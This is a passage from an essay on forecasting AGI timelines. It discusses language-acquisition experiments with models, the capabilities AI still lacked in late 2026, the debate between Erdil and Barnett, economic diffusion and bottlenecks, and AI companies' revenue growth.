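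Larger models do better on most of the altered languages. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with newer models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on the matching version of English.

| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
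| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker moved four words later | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Shuffled by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Shuffled at random | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Most of the improvement that Jia and colleagues attribute to scale appears between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and making Qwen 28 times larger adds comparatively little. The newer models had also been trained on ordinary language before the experiment, so they may have needed to learn only how the researchers had scrambled it, whereas a child starts without knowing any language. The results therefore show that models already trained on a language can learn many unnatural variants of it, but not that models without that training would learn those variants easily.

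People may not be a clear standard either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by coauthors of the original study, cites an experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. If that result holds, learning such a language would not clearly set a model apart from people.

### Training on a child's share of words

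A more direct test of the poverty argument is to train a model on about as much language as a child hears. Children have heard roughly 50 million words by age five, while developers train commercial models on trillions. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to build the best model they can from 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results.

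The usual test has 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best models scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Most models were also trained on the same text several times, in some cases ten, while a child hears each sentence once. The type of text made surprisingly little difference, with GPT-2 models scoring the same after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia.

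These averages include a lot of easy grammar. Yang and colleagues concentrated on four rules that linguists use in poverty arguments, and removed from the training text the sentences that directly support the correct rule for each. With 10 million words, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) scored above chance on all four:

- 78% on when "want to" can become "wanna";
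- 68% on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about;
- 56% on forming yes/no questions;
- 53% on what words like "herself" can refer to.

Guessing would give 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to such rules. But their baseline, a much cruder model that sees only the previous four words, scored 77% on "wanna" and 61% on yes/no questions after the same training. A model can evidently get those scores without representing sentence structure, which weakens two of the four results. The transformer's ten-point lead on the second rule in the list is better evidence.

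More text helped with some constructions more than others. With 100 million words and no sentences removed, the transformer reached 73% on "herself" but only 52% on yes/no questions. In one study, children's scores on such questions rose from 38% to 80% between roughly ages four and five, although they took a different kind of test. GPT-5.4, which had far more training, scored above 90% in every category.

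Buckner suggests testing the philosophical dispute experimentally, by building some systems on nativist principles and others on empiricist ones. Yang and colleagues did this on a small scale. They gave one model a bias towards the grammatical structure of sentences, trained another on nested brackets first, and made a third concentrate on recent words early in training. The grammatical bias raised scores most on general tests and helped with yes/no questions and the use of "herself". It didn't help with limits on how questions can be formed, where a combination of the other two biases worked better. The right structure can evidently make learning more efficient, but no single bias closed the gap between the models and children.

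Bazin and colleagues conclude that models' results have not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument, because high scores still require more data than humans get. They add that the models' failures don't prove that innate grammar is necessary, because another learner with general biases might succeed.

GPT-5.4's scores may matter more to a forecaster than the unresolved question about children. A company that wants a machine to write grammatical English can train it on more text. But learning as efficiently as a child does becomes important where data is scarce, as it may be for many jobs.

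### Whether training can replace evolution

If the nativists are right about people, evolution must have produced the innate structure, and that required no understanding of grammar or physics. Training, like evolution, is a search, so perhaps it can find equivalent structure without anyone having to discover it first.

Marcus says one of the weakest replies he has heard is that evolution is just another form of learning. If "learning" covers evolution, he says, it covers everything either side believes, and the original question remains. He also thinks it may be foolish to make each AI system repeat a large part of a billion years of evolution.

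He is right that the new label doesn't make children blank slates. But the reply does address a question that matters to forecasters, which is whether researchers must identify the missing structure themselves. The computation required is also less daunting than he implies, because developers can train a model once and copy it, as a species passes on its genes. Models also learn from text written by people who already have whatever structure evolution provided, so training may recover some of that structure with far less computation than evolution needed.

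*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) deliberately tries a version of this. It describes a child's starting point as a set of expectations about what any language can be like. To give a model similar expectations, the project trains it on a large family of randomly generated artificial languages and no natural text. The model cannot succeed by memorising one language, so it has to learn to pick up a new one from a short sample. The resulting structure is in effect innate to the finished model, but the researchers specified only the family of languages, not the rules the model should learn.

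Current models may not be blank slates either. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), Chemla and Nefdt dispute that language models are general learners without biases. Marcus points out that developers choose the number of layers, the learning rule and much else before training starts. Those choices came from years of trial and error, so part of the search took place outside training.

The reply is limited because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to match evolution's results, and a different search may find different structure. The experiments with impossible languages suggest that it often does, since large models can learn patterns that no human language uses. A forecaster who accepts the reply can drop the requirement that someone first understand innate knowledge, but still needs separate evidence about how long the search will take.

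### People who favour learning but doubt language models

Empiricism does not lead straight to short timelines, since LeCun and Sutton are empiricists and neither expects language models to become AGI. In November 2018, LeCun wrote that deep learning would be part of the solution but that something was obviously missing, according to The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*. Earlier that year, he had said that much of intelligence has nothing to do with language, according to *LeCun: Language is the next frontier for AI—or not*. In a later interview, *AI critic Gary Marcus*, Marcus said that he and LeCun agreed that scaling alone was not enough, though they still disagreed about innateness.

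Sutton went further in 2025 and called large language models a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarises his argument that language models cannot learn on the job, so however large they become, AI will need a new architecture that learns continually. Sutton expects such a system to learn as it acts, like any animal, so developers won't need a separate training phase. His doubts are consistent with his essay, which recommended methods that discover things for themselves, because a language model gets much of its knowledge from what people have already written.

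LeCun and Sutton reject most innate knowledge but still think AGI requires new inventions, so their forecasts face the same uncertainty as a nativist's. The more discoveries remain and the harder they are, the later the date, whether the missing piece is a built-in theory of objects or a better way to learn. Only people who reject most innate knowledge and also believe that present methods are the right kind of learning can expect scaling to supply the rest.

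A nativist can also have a short timeline. If automated researchers can test thousands of possible innate structures, they might find the right ones within a few years. Marcus complained in 2018 that nobody had searched systematically for the innate knowledge that would help most across many tasks. AI could do that search.

An invented example gives an idea of how much this belief can matter. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% if general learning is enough and 20% if researchers must discover built-in structure. One is 70% confident that general learning is enough, and the other only 30%. Their forecasts are

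0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

They disagree strongly about innateness, but their forecasts for AGI by 2035 differ by only 12 percentage points. If both also expect AI to help find the missing structure, they might raise the 20% to 35%, which would shrink the gap to 6 points. The disagreement would affect their forecasts more if they were surer of their views on innateness, or if general learning made AGI by then nearly certain. General learning doesn't make it nearly certain because, as LeCun and Sutton show, even a committed empiricist can believe that nobody has yet found the right way for a machine to learn.

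## How hard the missing capabilities are

LeCun and Sutton think machines need a better way to learn, and other forecasters have their own lists of what AI lacks. A missing capability is one that a milestone requires and AI does not yet have, so what counts as missing depends on the milestone. A machine that can't hold a screwdriver could still be an Automated Coder, or AGI as the LEAP survey defines it, but it couldn't do every human job.

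### What AI still lacked in late 2026

The capabilities usually named as missing are learning on the job, coherence over long tasks, reliability, original research and physical skill. Progress on them has been very uneven.

New employees get better over their first months. A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed after release, so the model can improve only by keeping notes. In 2025 Patel called this a huge problem that nobody would solve within a few years, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Douglas's prediction now looks too optimistic. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) gave AI agents a fixed sequence of tasks and let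 them keep what they had worked out, but not change their weights. It concluded that learning from one task to the next was still a key challenge.

Such learning is also hard to measure, because a stronger model may score higher without learning anything. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) therefore uses tasks with a shared hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same idea to a series of machine-learning research projects. Another part of the problem is that new training can erase old skills, which Sutton considers "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

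Coherence has improved much faster. By the summer of 2026, METR's longest 50% time horizon was about 14 hours, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and much office work meets neither condition.

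Reliability lags behind. By spring, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was only about three hours, and when an AI succeeds at 80% of its tasks, someone else still has to find the failures. Halstead, in the AI Futures Project's August update, thought an Automated Coder might have to wait for better "epistemics and alignment" even if AI had the technical skill. Without these, companies might not be able to trust its judgement or aims.

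Original research has changed the most. In early 2025, the forecaster Ege Erdil had never seen a language model propose an interesting new mathematical definition. Mowshowitz has since reported that Claude and Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable results.

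Physical skill is the hardest to assess from these successes, because software, mathematics and screen-based games don't require it. Douglas expected robotics to start working much faster than people thought, though only some milestones require robotics.

### The argument that the rest will fall too

In March 2025 Erdil discussed his forecasts with Matthew Barnett, another researcher who worked at Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Barnett thought his own timelines might be the shortest at the organisation and Erdil's the longest. He offered an argument that he called vague but somewhat persuasive:

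1. AI needs a limited number of broad abilities to do everything people do.
2. Three of them fell in about ten years: game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s.
3. Perhaps three or four remain, such as acting on long plans, combining sight with language, and robotics.
4. The rest will fall at about the same rate.
5. AI will therefore have all of them in 10 to 15 years.

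Erdil disputed the fourth step. He argued that developers had increased computing power by about nine orders of magnitude (a billion times) while AI gained those three abilities, or about three orders for each. He expected just over three more orders by 2030, enough for perhaps one more ability, after which growth in computing power would slow. Barnett called this a very good point.

The objection makes a large difference to the date. If three abilities remain and each takes three orders of magnitude more computing power, AI needs nine in total. If developers add three by 2030 and then only double their computing power each year, the other six would take another 20 years, until 2050. But this calculation assumes that computing power sets the pace. If AI takes over much of the research, developers might develop the remaining abilities with less computing power.

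Erdil also doubted the count in the third step. People notice some abilities only once AI has most of the others and still lacks them. LeCun used to ask language models what would happen if someone moved one object on top of another. Models got better at such questions, but this did not transform the economy, so something else must have been missing. Someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two problems remained.

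### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's observation that machines find a one-year-old's perception and movement harder than board games supports the opposite inference. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors needed to see, move and pursue goals for millions of years, but nobody's survival depended on algebra until recently. The argument goes:

1. Evolution has optimised people heavily for some tasks and hardly at all for others.
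2. Machines catch up with people sooner on the tasks evolution neglected.
3. Most of what AI has mastered so far is of that kind.
4. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than past progress suggests.

Erdil added that we can tell which tasks evolution has optimised because people should differ little in how well they do them. Chess computers needed about a 100,000-fold gain from computing power and software combined to go from a middling club player to a world champion. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so evolution can't have been selecting hard for chess. By contrast, nearly everyone can assemble IKEA furniture, which Barnett proposed as a test for robots.

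The second step is the weak one. Almost everyone can hold a conversation, so by Erdil's criterion conversation should have been among the last abilities AI acquired, yet language models mastered it before advanced mathematics. They had trillions of words to learn from, so the amount of data developers can get may matter as much as what evolution did. Erdil allowed for counterexamples and called his rule a tendency. He also put the chance above 80% that a trillion tokens of AI systems carrying out plans would be enough to give existing models the agency they lacked, meaning the ability to make, adapt and carry out plans. On that view the obstacle is the cost of producing the data, which could fall quickly.

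The paradox also gives no date, only a rough order. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, his essay of April 2025, Erdil (2025) used it to argue that the last tasks will be expensive to automate. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at research tasks that take many steps. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as human brains before it can do all remote work. Brains perform perhaps 10^15 operations a second each, or about 10^25 for everyone alive. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10^20 operations in 20 years, so spending $10 trillion a year would buy

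10^13 × 3 × 10^20 ÷ (3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 10^26 operations a second

or about ten times the human total. The estimate depends on AI using computing power no better than brains do. Erdil admits that it is unclear whether it will.

### What Erdil and Barnett disagreed about

The two men gave forecasts for several milestones. The table includes two forecasts that Erdil made on other occasions. The 2023 figure comes from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue in which Cotra said 13 years and Kokotajlo said 4.

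| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years |
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI can do any job that could be remote | 30 years |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 20 years |
| March 2025 | Erdil | Economic growth above 5% for several years | About 35 years |
| March 2025 | Barnett | Economic growth above 5% for several years | 10–15 years |
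| March 2025 | Barnett | Economic growth above 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more |

Erdil's March and April medians for remote work differ by ten years, although the milestones are almost the same, which suggests that his medians were rough. He also gave a 30% chance of full remote automation within ten years, so the two forecasts overlap more than the medians imply. Both men thought a breakthrough was most likely in the next five to ten years, because computing power could not keep growing so fast afterwards.

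They agreed about most of AI's faults too. Claude had needed about 72 hours to escape from a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had been trained on countless guides to the game. When something unexpected happened, models often decided that the game was broken. Erdil described a test by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limits of language models. One of ten files held a password worth $3, and opening a file cost $1. Finding the password would cost $5.50 on average, so the sensible choice was not to play, but models usually played and lost money.

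Barnett accepted the examples but expected developers to fix such faults within a few years, as they had fixed earlier ones. Erdil thought it would take longer. He had seen new puzzles replace old ones without becoming any harder for a person, so he saw no trend to extrapolate. Barnett said their disagreement depended mainly on transfer learning, which is how much training on one skill improves others. If transfer is broad, developers could remove many faults at once by fixing a few general weaknesses; otherwise, they must collect data for each kind of work separately.

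Erdil had already moved his forecast to an earlier date after being too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and AI revenue. In 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might earn $30–100 billion a year in ten years' time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached an annualised revenue of $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

He also said that rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of agency, or sudden competence at Pokémon games for which the model had no guide, would change his mind more than revenue had. GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026, also without a guide. Those games are much shorter than Pokémon, so the result doesn't fully meet his standard, but it comes close and should move his forecast earlier.

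Both men later joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, as Fortune reported. Its founders expect full automation to take 10 to 30 years, according to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, which retells an interview in *The New York Times*. That range includes most of what each man had said.

### The same scores, different dates

People can also agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise and still give very different dates. In Epoch AI's example from early 2025, Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031, while Erdil's median for AI that can do remote work was around 2045. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to their views on how well benchmarks measure progress towards such AI.

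Lifland thinks a longer time horizon reflects a general skill at long tasks, which includes noticing mistakes, breaking problems down and changing approach when something isn't working. He told AXRP that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks should in some sense be easier than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, because a system that can manage a century of work already has most of the skills it needs for five centuries. He also thinks automating programming could soon lead to automating AI research, and then everything else.

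Erdil thinks that long tasks require many separate abilities and that a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work. He therefore thinks a high score on tidy programming tasks is weak evidence about when AI will do either kind of work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar criticism even of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks written by hundreds of experts.

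Most forecasters may not be like this pair. In a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, those who expected that before 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were about as accurate as people with longer timelines. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. A year of good benchmark forecasts therefore did little to show which group was right about AGI.

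Revenue distinguished the two views better, because it depends on whether customers find AI useful. The survey's median forecast for the three companies was $16 billion, about half their actual revenue. This counts against the idea that AI was improving mainly on tests, though a company can earn a lot from tools that don't replace workers.

### The argument about novel tasks

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the AI researcher Abram Demski debated a critic, Tsvi, who wanted every step of the case for early AGI spelled out. Demski gave roughly even odds that AI would be improving itself without limit by 2029. Tsvi thought confident forecasts of this kind rested on the following argument:

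1. AI keeps succeeding at tasks it couldn't do before.
2. It still does much worse at truly novel or creative tasks.
3. Present research will soon produce AI that succeeds at those too, because of the pattern in step 1.

Step 3 follows only with another premise. One candidate is that AI's successes have been getting steadily more novel and will continue to. Another is that AI needn't be creative itself, because it can help human researchers invent creative AI. Tsvi asked what justifies the first premise. Tsvi thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that evolution found and people mostly have not.

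Demski first said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Tsvi replied that models learn from human writing, so progress might stop at just that level. Demski conceded this and offered a better argument. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on answers that a computer can check raises it further. Developers had made both changes within about two years, so he expected them to find others.

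The mathematical results of 2026 support Demski's view. One of his examples of AI's weakness was that it wrote plausible proofs of new theorems with a basic error hidden in them, and AI has since proved famous conjectures. But Tsvi was asking for something more specific, the ability to form a concept independently, as a child grasps what a chair is before learning the word. It is unclear whether proving a conjecture requires that ability. Erdil asked for an interesting new definition, which is easier to check.

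Someone at their debate compared Demski's replies to whack-a-mole, because he could suggest a fix for each weakness Tsvi named but should expect other weaknesses that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that developers can try again whenever they fail, and that AI may be able to help once it is good enough at research. This is a good reason to expect success eventually, but it supports a date as early as 2029 only if few obstacles remain or AI begins helping soon.

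### When a named obstacle falls

Some people have changed their minds within months. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year, and by February she found those about software far too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked prominent forecasters and found that everyone who revised a date between January and April moved it earlier.

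Others point to capabilities that models still lack. Wiblin found the evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it looked, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world work. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that companies would have little reason to train models on one skill after another if they were close to building a machine that learns as people do.

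Naming another obstacle can be reasonable, because nobody knows how many there are. Suppose a forecaster thinks one to five obstacles remain before AGI, with each number equally likely, and expects each obstacle to take five years. Her average is three obstacles, or 15 years. If researchers overcome one tomorrow and AGI doesn't arrive, she can rule out the possibility that there was only one. Between one and four remain, an average of 2.5, so her forecast drops to 12.5 years rather than 10. She should shorten her forecast, but by less than the five years she had allowed for that obstacle. Since it took much less time than she expected, she should also allow less time for the others.

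A skeptic's case is stronger if she named the remaining obstacles beforehand and has a separate reason to think they are hard. Learning on the job meets both conditions, since Patel stressed it before the advances of 2026 and AI still does poorly on tests of it. Her case is weak if she called an obstacle decisive before AI overcame it, or if she describes the next one so vaguely that no result could show AI had overcome it.

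In 2025, Erdil predicted that AI would probably gain another ability as important as mathematical reasoning by 2030. He guessed that it would be something other than agency, such as handling long documents. If he is right, he will have little reason to change his AGI forecast. But if AI gains agency first, he will need to reconsider it, because the lack of agency was his main reason for expecting AGI to take decades.

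## How fast capability changes the economy

In March 2025, Erdil forecast that rapid economic growth would follow only about five years after AI could do any remote job, so he expected most of the wait to come before that capability exists. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come afterwards. They attribute it to diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, firms and institutions.

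### Four stages between a model and its effects

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the first stage invention, in which developers find new methods, such as large language models, that let AI do new things. The cost of computing slows this stage. They suspect that researchers' tendency to crowd around a few popular ideas slows it too. Some knowledge also can't be learned from existing text. Finding out whether a drug works, for example, requires testing it on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may do that.

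When companies then turn capabilities into products, the main obstacle is reliability. AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play to become superhuman at chess, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Tests can also make a product look more reliable than it is. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness.

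The third stage is individual adoption. A company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these people still have to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

In the last stage, organisations and laws change. Electricity had no clear effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Change can stall altogether when many parties have to agree to it. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

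Disappointing models and breakthroughs both mainly affect the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think neither should change anyone's mind about the overall pace, even if progress in that stage speeds up without limit.

This conclusion holds only if the later stages stay slow as models improve, but some of the limits on those stages are partly limits of the AI itself. For example, a product built on an unreliable model will be unreliable. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, which is a serious obstacle for a model that learns from text but a smaller one for a system that learns on the job as a new employee does. A forecaster should therefore expect faster diffusion after a breakthrough in learning on the job, but not necessarily after an AI proves another famous theorem.

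Narayanan has since added a condition to the claim. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

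output multiple = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If 80% of the work becomes instant, output rises at most fivefold. Suppose an accountant spends four days a week preparing tax returns and one day meeting clients. If software prepared the returns instantly, she could meet clients all week and serve five times as many. Improving the software further would not let her serve more.

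The formula assumes that people can spend the time they save on the slow work, but that doesn't help when the slow part is waiting. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, instant discovery would bring the drug to patients after eight years instead of twelve. A company could test more drugs side by side, but each would still take eight years.

If AI automates half of the remaining 20% of work, the ceiling doubles from fivefold to tenfold, and automating half of what is left doubles it again. If people have no work left to do, this ceiling disappears, though energy, materials and land may impose others.

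People may also find ways around the slow step. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use clinical trials as an example. They criticise people who treat such trials as the end of the argument about AI and medicine, and ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. In a standard economic model that allows this kind of substitution, output is

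(machine work)^0.8 × (human work)^0.2

A hundredfold increase in machine work then raises output about 40-fold, and further increases keep raising it. Whether output has a ceiling therefore depends on how easily machine work can replace human work, which benchmarks do not measure.

A ceiling also doesn't determine how fast output rises to it. A fivefold rise takes 54 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the world's recent rate, but six years at 30%. Someone could accept that a fifth of all work will never speed up and still expect the economy to change radically within a decade. To expect gradual change, they must also believe that the other four-fifths will be slow to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor base that belief on their four stages.

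### Arguments for fast diffusion

Economists usually call growth explosive if it is around ten times as fast as today's, or about 30% a year. The main argument for it is that money cannot quickly produce more human workers, but if AI could do their work, a growing economy could buy more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed this argument against nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but high confidence in this unwarranted. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had stressed that growth may instead be limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve.

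In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool needed meetings, a contract, specialists to install it and training for its staff, while a doctor who wants a chatbot to check a treatment plan can just type it in. Alexander cites a 2024 study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. He also argues that hours of use don't measure importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

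Widespread use of AI does not guarantee a large economic effect. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many filings, the court may just have more to read. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in law and science often uses up AI's gains in this way. They add that earlier technology has already sped up the parts of a job that were easy to speed up, so AI tends to improve steps that weren't slowing the work down.

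But Alexander's scenario depends on adoption by only three groups: AI companies, governments and armed forces. It doesn't require every lawyer to become more productive. His argument is strong for AI companies, which face little regulation, know the technology well and already use their newest models to build the next ones. METR's findings at Anthropic support it. His argument is weaker for governments. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but that is weak evidence of how quickly a ministry changes its procedures.

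AI might also help with its own adoption. Alexander expects it to help with the intellectual and bureaucratic work of building robots and refitting factories, though he accepts that industry has more barriers than office work. He also doubts that the slow progress of self-driving cars shows a fixed limit on how quickly AI can be deployed. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need two decades of road data. Regulators would still want evidence that it was safe, but developing the product would take considerably less time.

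AI could also change the economy through new firms, which could design their work around it without having to change old procedures. Similarly, the owner of an old factory had to rebuild it to benefit from electricity, but someone building a new one could plan it around electric motors from the start. If a company designed around AI had much lower costs, established firms would have to copy it or lose customers.

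How long this takes depends on how fast the new firms grow. If they start with 1% of a market and their sales double every year relative to everyone else's, they would have half the market in six or seven years. If each doubling took three years, it would take 20 years. New firms also need licences, suppliers and their customers' trust, so the change would probably be much faster in software than in medicine.

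### Revenue and use by late 2026

AI companies' sales have grown faster than most forecasters expected. According to Todd, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too optimistic.

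These figures are run rates, which project a recent period's revenue over a full year. The first two rows of the table come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| July–August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
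| October–November 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion | About $131 billion |

Anthropic's latest run-rate revenue figure, $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, comes from a regulatory filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Anthropic warned in the same filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI's growth has already slowed sharply. Forlini reported on 4 December that OpenAI's run rate had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's own expectations (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026).

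Combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. It then grew by about a quarter in three or four months, a pace that would roughly double it in a year. The comparison is rough, because companies calculate run rates differently and outsiders' estimates can be far off. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected OpenAI's figure to $50 billion. A slowdown at one company may also have little to do with diffusion. Forlini mentions strong competition from Anthropic and Google, as well as early testers who disliked GPT-6.2, but customers who switch to a rival are still using AI.

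You and Bye ask whether revenue has grown because AI is improving or because existing AI is still spreading. If each improvement brings in new uses and new customers, revenue can keep growing quickly for as long as AI improves. If customers are mostly catching up with what AI could already do, growth should slow within a few years even if the models get much better. Coding agents probably caused much of the jump in revenue in 2026, so future growth depends partly on whether AI can do for other office work what it did for coding.

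Use of AI at work has also grown a little faster than expected, but from a low level. A survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But people used AI for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, which the study estimated would raise labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. By the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected. If AI still saved about a quarter of the time on each task, as the earlier figures imply, productivity would rise by about 1.4%, a useful gain but one that would be hard to detect in national statistics. Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had predicted.

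In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that AI had given most people no tangible new goods, and that society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions. He thinks the whole process of change could take a century.

AI revenue can grow at a record rate while its economic effects stay small because the industry is still tiny. You and Bye put all generative AI revenue at close to $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy. They calculate that if the leading companies' revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, though they don't endorse this as a forecast. Evidence from the coming years should therefore distinguish the two views much better than evidence from 2026 did. Starting from $131 billion, four years of tripling would give about $10.6 trillion,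 while four years of 30% growth would give $374 billion.

### How slow adoption can delay AGI

How a forecaster defines the milestone can determine whether diffusion affects the timeline. Ord's example of mass unemployability requires all four stages, while an Automated Coder can arrive before the last two have begun elsewhere in the economy. Two forecasters who agree about every future model could therefore give dates decades apart.

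If AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable work, the milestone may even move further away as AI improves. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that once machines can do a task, its price falls and people move on to tasks that machines can't do. If preparing tax returns became almost free, it would make up very little of the economy's value, and accountants would sell other services. A definition can avoid most of this problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance.

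Slow adoption could also delay the technology itself, because customers help pay for research. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. AI companies have already made commitments that assume this loop will continue. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has promised $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current run rate. OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in 2026. It holds about $130 billion, according to Forlini, but is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, perhaps because its revenue has stopped growing.

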